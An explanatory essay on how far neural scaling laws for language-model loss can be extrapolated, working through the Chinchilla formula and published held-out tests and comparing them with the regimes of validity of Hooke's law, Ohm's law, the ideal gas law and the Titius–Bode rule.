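# How far can neural scaling laws be extrapolated? Fitted curves compared with the empirical laws of physics

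## What is a neural scaling law, and what is it used to predict?

A neural scaling law is a curve that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers train models of different sizes, measure each one's performance, and fit a simple formula to the results. They can then use the formula to predict the performance of a larger model than any in the set. The resources are usually the model's size, the amount of text it learns from and the computation used in training. Performance usually means the model's error in predicting text, though some studies fit test scores instead.

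Developers use scaling laws mainly because large training runs are expensive. They can typically afford to train a model of the largest size only once (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*), so they use the results of cheaper runs to choose its design in advance. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reports that this practice is now routine, and adds that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change the answer. People also cite the curves in forecasts of what future systems will be able to do and what risks they will bring. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers let the quantity these curves predict inform shared safety standards.

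### Tokens, parameters and loss

The networks discussed here are language models. Given some text, a language model assigns each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities, and its size, N, is the number of parameters.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model's parameters start out random. As the model works through a very large body of text, it assigns a probability to each token based on the tokens before it, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the observed text more probable. The number of tokens the model works through is D. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the hope that the regularities a model absorbs this way will help it predict text it was not trained on.

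The loss measures how far off the probabilities were. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives the words that actually follow these (invented) probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
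| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The negative logarithm is zero for a token the model gave a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The model's loss on this sentence is the average of the three values, 2.84. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 would lower the loss to 2.61. In practice, researchers run the same calculation over a much longer text, preferably one that was held out of the training data.

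The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 17, so the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. The loss also has an exact link to file compression. Greene explains that, with logarithms to base 2, the sum of the values is the number of bits needed to store the text for someone who has the model. The three words above would take about 12 bits. This is why Pachocki can describe pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

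A model's loss depends partly on how it is measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that scores vary with the dataset and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, the model has fewer tokens to predict, but each is harder to predict. Comparing models therefore requires a common measure. OpenAI, for example, used a fixed set of its own code to measure the 13 models that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) discuss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

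Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. It is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to process the token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a fuller count for six models and found that they agreed to within about 10%. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, C is about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

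### Power laws and the floor beneath them

Loss falls with surprising regularity as models and datasets grow. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that it follows a power law in model size, in data and in compute, over many orders of magnitude.

A power law has the form y = k/x^a, where k is a constant and a is the exponent. Its defining property is that multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a corresponding factor, whatever the starting value of x. With an exponent of 0.34, increasing x tenfold reduces y to 46% of its previous value, whether x goes from one million to ten million or from one trillion to ten trillion. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k − a log x, which is a straight line with slope −a when plotted on logarithmic axes, where each equal step represents multiplication by ten. Much of the appeal of a power law is that this line can be extrapolated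 with a ruler.

But loss cannot follow such a line all the way down. After "I really like" there are many sensible continuations, and even a perfect predictor could not know which one the writer chose. Text has some unpredictability of its own, and this puts a floor under the loss. The floor is the irreducible loss, E. Adding it to a power law bends the line. Suppose that E is 1.69 and that the part of the loss above the floor is 406.4/N^0.34 (both come from the fit that the next paragraphs describe, with the supply of data taken as unlimited):

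| Parameters | Part above the floor | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 2.04 | |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 1.85 | 9.4% |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 1.76 | 4.7% |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 1.72 | 2.3% |

The part of the loss above the floor, E, follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same 54% at every step. The total loss shrinks by less and less, and its curve on logarithmic axes flattens out towards 1.69. Subtracting E straightens the curve, but nobody can measure E directly without a perfect predictor of text. Researchers estimate it from the same runs they use to fit the rest of the formula, and the losses in those runs are all above E.

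### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss after pretraining. E is the irreducible loss, which they say should correspond to the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained model of finite size falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

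To test their analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. And 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, which makes the data term 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is then

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

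Both inputs lie outside the range of the fitted runs, so even this textbook value is an extrapolation. About 87% of the loss is a floor that scale cannot reduce. Halving the size term would take a model 7.7 times as large, and halving the data term would take about 12 times as much text. Doing both would require roughly ninety times the compute and lower the loss only from 1.94 to 1.81.

The formula is mainly used to decide how to split a compute budget between model size and training text. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can double the model's size only by halving the amount of text. Gopher, an earlier model with the same compute budget as Chinchilla, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its size term is 0.052, its data term is 0.251, and the formula's total is 1.99. The larger data term indicates that Gopher was too big for the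 amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, and Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts. They caution that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so more of the test text may have leaked into its training.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has become a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run. The exponents 0.34 and 0.28 are fitted estimates, not constants of nature. The 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues favoured much larger models trained on less text, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) repeated the Chinchilla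 fit on partly reconstructed data to check its estimates.

### Which stages of a model's life the curves cover

Chinchilla's loss describes only pretraining, but the models people use in 2026 also go through reinforcement learning (RL) afterwards. In RL, a model makes its own attempts at a task and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that this stage teaches skills such as solving science problems, writing code, and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and that pretraining loss does not depend on any of them.

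A trained model also uses compute each time it answers. A developer can let it reason at length first, or have it produce many independent solutions to the same problem. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* contrast this inference compute with the training compute that the classic laws describe. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the model, lets the model apply it. The classic laws cover only pretraining. The Chinchilla formula has terms for parameters and tokens, but none for rewards, reasoning time or tools.

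Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what a finished model can do. Strong models soon score near 100% on any single benchmark, after which it is no longer informative, so the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, such that a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The scale is arbitrary, so values are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, for instance, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an expected score of 25% at an ECI of 140 and 72% at 150. The ECI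 is calculated only from benchmark scores, not from compute or release date, so it is not itself a scaling law, though one can plot it against either. Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the ECI, as does some developers' practice of optimising for particular benchmarks.

### Three predictions that are easy to run together

When people say that scaling laws "predict" the next generation of AI, they may mean its loss, its abilities or its conduct. These are different predictions, and Gopher and Chinchilla show how much they can diverge.

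The formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.06 below Gopher's. A reader could have inferred from this that Chinchilla's abilities would probably be better, but not much more. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and nothing in the formula converts 0.06 of loss into 7.6 points. A panel of 73 forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress, expecting the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4%, a score Chinchilla passed in March 2022. The gain was also uneven, with Chinchilla doing better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

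A model can predict text better without behaving better or worse. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on one measure, toxicity. They generated 25,000 unprompted text samples from Chinchilla, scored them with an automatic classifier, and compared the scores with those of Gopher, which has a higher loss. The averages were 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a difference they call negligible. They concluded that toxicity in unprompted text is largely independent of loss. The test is narrow, since unprompted text from a raw pretrained model is very different from the behavior of an assistant that has tools and a user to please.

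Loss can still be a useful guide to ability. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks perceived real-world performance. But noticing a correlation afterwards is different from predicting abilities in advance. When OpenAI published its losses, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

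A forecast of ability thus needs a second relation, from loss to performance on tasks, and that relation must still hold after any gains from RL and inference compute. A forecast of conduct also needs to account for what the model's training rewards and the situations its users will put it in. Each of these steps could hold over one range of conditions and fail outside it. Anyone using a fitted curve therefore needs to know whether it supports a prediction of loss, ability or conduct, and how far beyond the original runs it does so. Physicists have had to ask how far their own fitted laws extend. Hooke's law, under which the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force pulling it, is also a straight line through measurements, and it also predicts the stretch for forces that nobody has tried.

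## How does physics treat laws that hold only under some conditions?

Physicists use many laws that they know fail under some conditions. Hooke's law is still useful for a spring that would snap under a large enough load, as is Ohm's law for a wire that would melt under a large enough current. This is reasonable because each law has a regime of validity, the range of conditions within which measurements have shown it to hold to a stated accuracy. Neither Hooke nor Ohm could have known the full range for his law. Each started with some measurements and a simple formula, and other people later found most of the limits.

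### Hooke's law and a steel bar

According to MacTutor's *Robert Hooke*, Hooke found an instance of his law in 1660 while designing balance springs for clocks. He wanted to keep the commercial advantage, so in 1675 he announced the law only as an anagram. In 1678 he published the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). The Physics Hypertextbook's *Springs* reproduces both. Earlier mechanics had relied on the idea, but the biographical entry *Hooke, Robert* credits him as the first to state it.

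In modern notation, Hooke's law is F = −kx, where x is the extension, k is the stiffness of the particular spring, and the minus sign means the spring pulls back. It holds for small extensions, after which the spring returns to its original length.

Objects as different as a clock spring and a glass rod obey the law for a very general reason. Let U(x) be the energy stored in an object stretched by x. If U is smooth, one can expand it around the resting length:

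U(x) = U(0) + U′(0)x + ½U″(0)x² + ⅙U‴(0)x³ + …

At rest there is no net force, so U′(0) is zero. The force is minus the slope of the energy, which gives

F = −kx − ½gx² − …

with k = U″(0) and g = U‴(0). Hooke's law is the first surviving term. The second term, divided by the first, is gx/2k, and this ratio estimates how wrong the law is at a given stretch.

A standard model gives the energy of two neighbouring atoms as ε[(r₀/r)¹² − 2(r₀/r)⁶], where r is the distance between them, r₀ is their resting distance and ε sets the strength of the bond. If the bond is stretched by a fraction s, the force pulling the atoms back together is (72ε/r₀)(s − 10.5s² + …). Hooke's law keeps only the first term, so it is off by about 1% when the stretch is 0.1%, and by about 10% when the stretch is 1%.

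A bar of mild steel has a stiffness, the ratio of stress (force per unit area) to strain, of about 200 GPa. It yields at a stress near 250 MPa, which corresponds to a strain of 0.125%. Someone who had tested the bar only below that point and extended the line to a strain of 1% would predict a stress of 2,000 MPa, eight times the yield stress. The actual stress at 1% strain is still fairly close to 250 MPa, because mild steel stretches for a while at a nearly constant load once it yields. When the load is removed, the bar recovers about 0.125% strain and the rest is permanent. High Point University's *Hooke's Law* similarly warns students that a spring stretched too far never returns to its original length.

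At a strain of 1%, the expansion implied an error of roughly 10%, but the line was off by a factor of eight. The expansion describes atoms that move apart but keep their neighbours. In yielding steel, whole rows of atoms slip past one another along defects in the crystal, called dislocations, and settle next to new neighbours. The next term of a series therefore estimates the error only while the mechanism behind the series stays the same. Yielding is a regime shift, a change in conditions after which the old fitted curve no longer describes the system. Engineers found it by pulling bars in testing machines until the line bent. They still do this because the yield point differs between grades of steel and they would not trust a calculation alone.

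Rubber departs from the line gradually, without yielding. A rubber band stretched to twice its length springs back, but its force is not proportional to its extension. The pull comes mostly from long, coiled chains of molecules, which have fewer possible arrangements when straightened. The simplest theory gives a stress of G(λ − 1/λ²), where λ is the stretched length divided by the original length and G is a constant of the material. Near λ = 1, this is a straight line with slope 3G. At λ = 2, the line gives a stress of 3G, while the theory gives 1.75G. Because the error grows smoothly, a few measurements at moderate stretches can reveal it before it becomes large.

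### Ohm's first law was wrong

Georg Simon Ohm, a schoolteacher in Cologne, published a different law before the one that now has his name. In 1825 he connected wires of various lengths to a voltaic pile, an early battery, and measured how strongly the current acted on a magnetic needle. Kenneth Caneva describes the result in the biographical entry *Ohm, Georg Simon*. For six thin wires between 1 and 75 feet long, the data fitted

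v = 0.41 log(1 + x)

where v is the fraction of the force lost, compared with a short thick wire, and x is the length in feet. Ohm put the formula into a more general form, found that further experiments confirmed it quite well, and took it to be the law he was looking for.

Ohm's formula cannot hold for long wires. Setting v, the fraction of the current's effect that is lost, equal to 1 gives a length x of about 274 feet, less than four times the length of his longest wire. The formula predicts that the whole effect is lost at that length, and that more than the whole effect is lost with a longer wire. Caneva thinks Ohm did believe that a long enough wire would stop the effect completely. Meanwhile, Peter Barlow, working in England, had concluded that current falls roughly as the inverse square root of the wire's length. The two laws available in 1825 were both wrong, although each was fitted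 to honest data.

Part of the trouble was the battery, whose output drifted as the current altered the liquid inside it. At the suggestion of the physicist Johann Poggendorff, Ohm replaced it with a thermocouple, a pair of junctions between copper and bismuth. The University of Flensburg's *Ohm's Torsion Balance and his Second Law on Contact Electricity* explains the set-up: one junction sat in ice water and the other in boiling water, which fixed the temperature difference and with it the voltage. The new data, published in 1826, fitted

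X = a/(b + x)

where X is the strength of the current's effect. Ohm then varied the temperature. The constant a changed and b did not, so he identified a with the driving force of the source and b with the resistance of the rest of the circuit. This is a large step beyond curve fitting. Each constant now had a physical meaning, and another experimenter could change one while leaving the other alone.

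The new formula may also explain Barlow's mistake. It implies that near any length x, the current falls as a power of length with exponent x/(b + x). That exponent is close to 0 for short wires, close to 1 for long ones, and one half where the wire has the same resistance as the rest of the circuit. An experimenter working near that point would find that current falls as the inverse square root of length, and would predict the wrong current for much longer wires.

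In *The Galvanic Circuit Investigated Mathematically* (1827), Ohm gave the law its lasting form, S = A/L, where S is the current, A is the sum of the voltages, and L is what he called the reduced length of the circuit, now known as its resistance. He did not vouch for the law in circuits where the current causes chemical changes. He put these in an appendix because they still needed a more accurate test, for which he had "neither time nor means". With the conditions that later physicists added, the law states that current is proportional to voltage in a metal conductor at a constant temperature and in an unchanged physical state.

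Only measurement can show how exactly Ohm's law holds. According to the preface to the 1891 English edition of Ohm's book, Henry Cavendish investigated this in 1781, in unpublished experiments on a solution in wide and narrow tubes. He wanted to know which power of the current the opposing force follows, and his four series of experiments gave 1.08, 1.03, 0.976 and 1.00. Ohm's law requires an exponent of exactly 1. In the 1870s, Arthur Schuster obtained readings that seemed to violate the law. The British Association set up a committee under James Clerk Maxwell, and George Chrystal ran new experiments in Cambridge. According to Davies and Marsh (1985), the experiments supported the law, and Schuster's deviations turned out to come from using a particular kind of meter with alternating current, not from a limit of the law.

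### Why metals obey Ohm's law, and where it fails

In 1900 Paul Drude offered a mechanism. Suppose that a metal contains n free electrons per unit volume, each with charge e and mass m, and that on average an electron travels for a time τ between collisions. An electric field E accelerates each electron at eE/m. Each collision sends the electron off in a random direction, so the field has only the time τ to act and produces an average drift speed of eEτ/m. The current per unit area is n times e times this speed:

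J = (ne²τ/m)E

The conductivity, ne²τ/m, does not depend on the electric field E as long as the field does not change the carrier density n or the mean time between collisions τ. Under that condition, current is proportional to field, which is Ohm's law.

For copper, n is about 8.5 × 10²⁸ per cubic metre, and a collision time τ of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds gives the measured conductivity, about 6 × 10⁷ siemens per metre. This match is weak evidence for the model, because physicists usually work out τ from the conductivity in the first place. The model is more useful for showing that Ohm's law holds when the field hardly disturbs the collisions. Electrons in copper move at random at about 1.6 million metres per second, and a current of one ampere per square millimetre adds a drift of less than a tenth of a millimetre per second, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the random speed. Reversing the field reverses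 the current, so an expansion of J in powers of E has no squared term, and the first correction is of the order of that ratio squared.

In an ordinary wire, heating makes Ohm's law fail long before the electric field is strong enough to do so directly. A tungsten lamp filament has more than ten times as much resistance at its working temperature as when cold, because its vibrating atoms scatter electrons more often, which shortens the time τ between collisions. The current through the lamp therefore rises more slowly than the voltage. Anyone can test this explanation by using pulses too brief to warm the filament. The current is then proportional to the voltage again.

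A diode, a junction that passes current easily in one direction only, has a curve of its own:

I = I₀(e^(V/V_T) − 1)

Here V is the voltage, I₀ is a small constant current, and V_T is about 0.026 volts at room temperature. Close to zero the curve is nearly a straight line, so someone who tested a diode only at microvolts would mistake it for a resistor. The next term of the expansion gives the line a relative error of about V/2V_T, or 2% at one millivolt. At a tenth of a volt, the true current is about twelve times what the line predicts.

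Drude's condition that the drift speed be small compared with the electrons' random speed fails in silicon under strong fields. At tens of thousands of volts per centimetre, the ratio of the two speeds is close to one, whereas in copper it was negligible. The electrons lose energy to the crystal much faster, and their drift speed levels off at roughly 100 kilometres per second.

Superconductivity was discovered in 1911, when Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero and its resistance dropped to less than he could measure. The smooth resistance curve at higher temperatures had given no sign of this drop. An accepted explanation, in which electrons move in pairs that ordinary collisions do not slow, came only in 1957. During those 46 years, physicists could still measure precisely the temperature at which each metal's ordinary resistance ended, and tabulate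 it for one metal after another.

### A limit in the wrong place

The accepted limits of a law can also be too narrow. Silicon wires doped with phosphorus, which supplies free electrons, had shown a sharp rise in resistivity below a thickness of about 10 nanometres. Physics World's *Ohm's law holds down to atomic scale* (2012) reports that physicists had generally expected quantum effects to cause large departures from Ohm's law in wires this thin.

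Weber and colleagues (2012), in *Ohm's Law Survives to the Atomic Scale*, found that Ohm's law held in wires built in silicon, the narrowest of which was four atoms (1.5 nanometres) wide and one atom tall. They used the tip of a scanning microscope to draw a track on a silicon surface, filled it with phosphorus and grew more silicon on top. At 4.2 kelvin, current plotted against voltage gave a straight line for all five wires, and their average resistivity was close to that of bulk silicon with similar doping.

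The older wires had failed because of their surroundings. Where silicon meets a material with a different electrical response, electrons that would otherwise carry current stay bound to phosphorus atoms. This lowered n, the density of mobile electrons in Drude's model, and the effect grew as the wire became thinner. Burying the wire in silicon removed the boundary. The 10-nanometre limit therefore applied to wires with an exposed surface, not to Ohm's law in silicon generally.

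Quantum theory does supply a limit of its own, and it concerns length more than width. Weber and colleagues calculated resistance as

R = (h/2e²N)(1 + L/l)

where h is Planck's constant, N is the number of channels open to the electrons, L is the wire's length and l is the distance an electron travels between collisions, here about 8 nanometres. If L is much larger than l, resistance is proportional to length, as Ohm found. In the narrowest wire, 106 nanometres long, the extra 1 contributes about 7% of the total. In a 20-nanometre wire it contributes 29%.

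The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Resistivity varied fourfold among the five wires, though with no steady trend in width, and the narrowest wire had a measured resistance of 82 kilohms, compared with a calculated 31 kilohms. The measurements rule out the exponential rise seen before, but they test proportionality far less precisely than is possible with an ordinary piece of metal.

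### A better equation for gases

Sometimes physicists can repair a law near its edge. For one mole of gas, the ideal gas law is pV = RT, with pressure p, volume V, temperature T and a constant R. It treats molecules as points that ignore one another. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals allowed for two things it leaves out. Molecules take up room, so he replaced V by V − b. They also attract one another, which lowers the pressure by a/V²:

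p = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

Dividing by the ideal pressure and expanding gives

pV/RT = 1 + (b − a/RT)/V + b²/V² + …

The ideal gas law is the leading term of an expansion in density, and it becomes exact as the density approaches zero. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the correction is about 0.4% at 25 litres, roughly the gas's volume at atmospheric pressure. At one litre, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar, the van der Waals equation gives 22.4, and the measured value is about 22.

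The ideal gas law is therefore a special case of the van der Waals equation, which also gives an estimate of the ideal gas law's error. But the van der Waals equation is itself inaccurate at the critical point, where the distinction between liquid and gas disappears. It predicts that pV/RT is 0.375 there for every substance, while the measured value for carbon dioxide is about 0.27. Engineers who need accuracy near this point use equations with many more fitted constants.

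### A rule that Neptune broke

People often cite such cases as evidence that science refines its laws rather than overturning them. The Titius–Bode rule is a good test of this claim because it was also a simple fit that made successful predictions. Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised it in the 1760s and 1770s. In astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun), it puts the planets' distances from the Sun at 0.4 and then at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵐ, for m = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

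| Body | Rule | Observed | Known when the rule appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | yes |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | yes |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | yes |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | yes |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | no, found in 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | yes |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | yes |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | no, found in 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | no, found in 1846 |

The Titius-Bode rule for planetary distances extrapolated successfully to Uranus, at twice Saturn's distance from the Sun, and Ceres, the largest asteroid, filled a gap in its sequence. An astronomer in 1802 had good reason to be impressed. But the rule placed the next planet, Neptune, 29% too far from the Sun. No later theory yields the rule as a special case, the way the van der Waals equation yields the ideal gas law, and proposed revisions of the Titius-Bode rule still have no accepted mechanism.

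Neptune did not fit the rule, but its discovery was a success for Newton's law of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to predict where in the sky an unseen planet should be, and Johann Galle found it within one degree of that position. Le Verrier had started from roughly the distance the rule gives, and his final figure for the distance was still too large. He then tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed. The discrepancy, 43 seconds of arc per century, remained until Einstein's general relativity explained it in 1915. Newton's law was refined in the sense that the saying intends, because Einstein's theory gives nearly the same results as Newton's wherever gravity is weak and motion is slow.

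### What survives a change of theory

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that Newton's mechanics is not really a special case of Einstein's, because words such as "mass" have changed their meaning. Mass is conserved in Newton's theory but can turn into energy in Einstein's. More importantly here, Kuhn also argued that scientists could protect any theory by restricting it to the phenomena and the precision that experiments have already covered. This would rescue even the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things released. But scientists would have no grounds for relying on such a restricted theory beyond the existing data, which would make it nearly useless.

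In "A Confutation of Convergent Realism" (1981), Larry Laudan argued against inferring that a theory is true because it succeeds. He listed theories that had worked well but whose central objects do not exist, among them phlogiston, the heat fluid called caloric, and the ether thought to carry light. The usual reply is that a theory's equations often survive after its objects are abandoned, as happened with Ohm's law. Ohm borrowed his equations from the theory of heat. The editor of the 1891 edition of his work quotes Maxwell's judgement that Ohm was "misled by the analogy between electricity and heat" and reached the true laws through a mistaken opinion. Drude later derived the same law by treating electrons as a classical gas, which would give metals a far higher heat capacity than they have. Quantum theory replaced that picture after 1927 but kept the conductivity formula ne²τ/m.

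In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright argued that the fundamental laws are strictly true only of idealised situations. She later argued that lawlike regularities mostly appear in stable, shielded arrangements that people have set up or, occasionally, that occur naturally. Ohm's law fits this second claim, even if not all of physics does. Ohm obtained it after replacing a drifting battery with a thermocouple held between ice and boiling water, and the atomic-scale wires obeyed it after their makers had buried them in silicon.

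The saying is most accurate as a claim about numbers. When a law has passed precise tests over a wide range, its successors have had to reproduce those results, even when they replaced the explanation behind them. As a claim about fitted curves in general, the saying is false, and it appeals to people partly because they mostly hear about the laws that survived. Ohm's law of 1827 is taught everywhere, but hardly anyone learns his law of 1825 or Barlow's square-root law, which also fitted their data.

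### Four things a physicist usually has

For a law that holds only under some conditions, physicists usually have a measured limit, a mechanism that explains it, an estimate of the law's error as conditions approach the limit, and a variable that shows how close the limit is.

| Law | Measured limit | Mechanism | Error estimate | Variable to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooke's law, mild steel | yield near 250 MPa | dislocations slip | next term of the energy expansion, before yield only | stress ÷ yield stress |
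| Ohm's law, silicon | levelling-off at tens of thousands of volts per centimetre | the field changes the collisions | grows at first as the square of the field | drift speed ÷ random speed |
| Ideal gas law | pressure falls short in dense gas | molecules attract and take up room | (b − a/RT)/V | volume per mole, compared with b and a/RT |
| Titius–Bode rule | Neptune | none accepted | none | none |

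Physicists do not always have a measured limit, a mechanism that explains it, and the right variable to track at the same time. They knew the critical temperatures of superconductors for decades before they had a mechanism. Yielding has a known mechanism and a very good variable, but the error estimate is useless when it matters most. Experimenters studying thin silicon wires had measured a limit and were tracking the wire's width, but the material around the wire was the important factor.

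The measured limit is the hardest of the four to do without, and finding it requires testing the law beyond that limit. For steel, this means breaking a few bars. Astronomers before 1846 could not test the Titius-Bode law this way because they knew of no planet beyond Uranus. They also had no mechanism from which to work out whether the doubling of distances should continue, and both of the law's predictions so far had been correct.

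## How far beyond the fitted runs have loss predictions held?

A developer can test a scaling law as soon as there is money for a larger training run, whereas astronomers could not test the Titius–Bode rule beyond Uranus until Neptune was discovered. The developer fits the curve to small runs, uses it to predict the loss of a larger run, then trains the larger model and compares its loss with the prediction. The larger run is called a held-out run because it was not used in the fit. The extrapolation factor is the compute of the held-out run divided by that of the largest run in the fit.

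### The published tests

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most famous test, which is also one of the longest extrapolations. OpenAI fitted L = aC^b + c, a power law in compute with a floor c, to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run. In the published chart, GPT-4's loss falls on the curve. OpenAI called the prediction highly accurate but gave no percentage error.

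DeepSeek reported something similar in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), again with a chart. Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model (2024) from runs of up to 10²² FLOP, then trained it with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much. However, Meta's published accuracy check covered answers to exam questions, not pretraining loss.

More recent tests are smaller and better documented. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) studied particle-physics models that sort jets (the sprays of particles from a collision) into 210 categories. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 combinations of model size and compute, keeping the best run at each, and only then trained five larger models. *ArchSpace* (2026) tested language models by freezing the fitted coefficients and then training at larger budgets. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) compares a new law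 with an older one, Quartet, for models that save compute by using low-precision numbers in their arithmetic. The test in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) is retrospective, because it uses Pythia, a public family of language models whose large members had existed for years.

| Test | Fitted on | Extrapolation factor | Error in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | smaller models of the same kind | about 10,000 | no figure published |
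| DeepSeek LLM | 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | about 1,000 | no figure published |
| Uslu and colleagues | up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 5 to 113 | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at worst |
| *ArchSpace* | a ladder of smaller models | larger budgets, same recipe | 0.32% on average, under 0.5% at worst |
| *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws*, Quartet law | 30 to 100 million parameters | 2 in model size | 0.39% on average |
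| *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* | 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | up to about 9 | 5.9% on average, 10.2% with deduplicated training text |

Pythia's errors are more than ten times those in the other rows. This is probably partly because its losses come from LAMBADA, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage. The loss on one chosen word is less regular than the average loss over a whole text.

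Stating a forecast's error as a percentage of the total loss makes the forecast look more accurate than it is, because most of the loss is a floor that every model shares. According to the Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss of a model like Chinchilla by 0.5% takes about 30% more compute. A forecast error of 0.5% is therefore as large as the improvement from about 30% more compute. This is still very good for most planning.

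The particle-physics losses lie even closer together. From the smallest to the largest of the five held-out models, the loss fell only 3.5%, from 0.786 to 0.758. The fitted law predicted a fall of 0.024, compared with the measured 0.028. Its average error was 0.26%, and it was fitted without any of the five results. Taking the middle result, 0.7675, as the prediction for all five would have given an average error of 0.9%, but only someone who already had the results could do that. The law's accuracy is a real success, though a more modest one than "within one percent at a hundred times the compute" suggests.

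All five models have almost the same ratio of compute to model size, so they saw about the same amount of data, and the test covers a range of model sizes but only about one amount of data. They also made about 2.8 passes through the jet dataset, whereas the fitted runs made less than one. Uslu and colleagues measured loss during training, so some of the large models' loss came from jets they had already seen. The prediction error was largest for the model nearest the fitted range, at about five times the compute, and smallest for one at 37 times. With only five runs, ordinary variation between runs hides any growth in error with distance from the fitted range.

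Loss predictions can fail even at a small extrapolation factor. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) describes a formula fitted to small models that read the same text up to 32 times. For 64 readings, twice the fitted maximum, it predicted that the loss of three models would rise by 0.003 to 0.013 bits per byte of text. The predicted direction was wrong. The errors were 0.008 to 0.026 bits per byte, larger than the predicted rise in every case, and none of the models had clearly begun to get worse.

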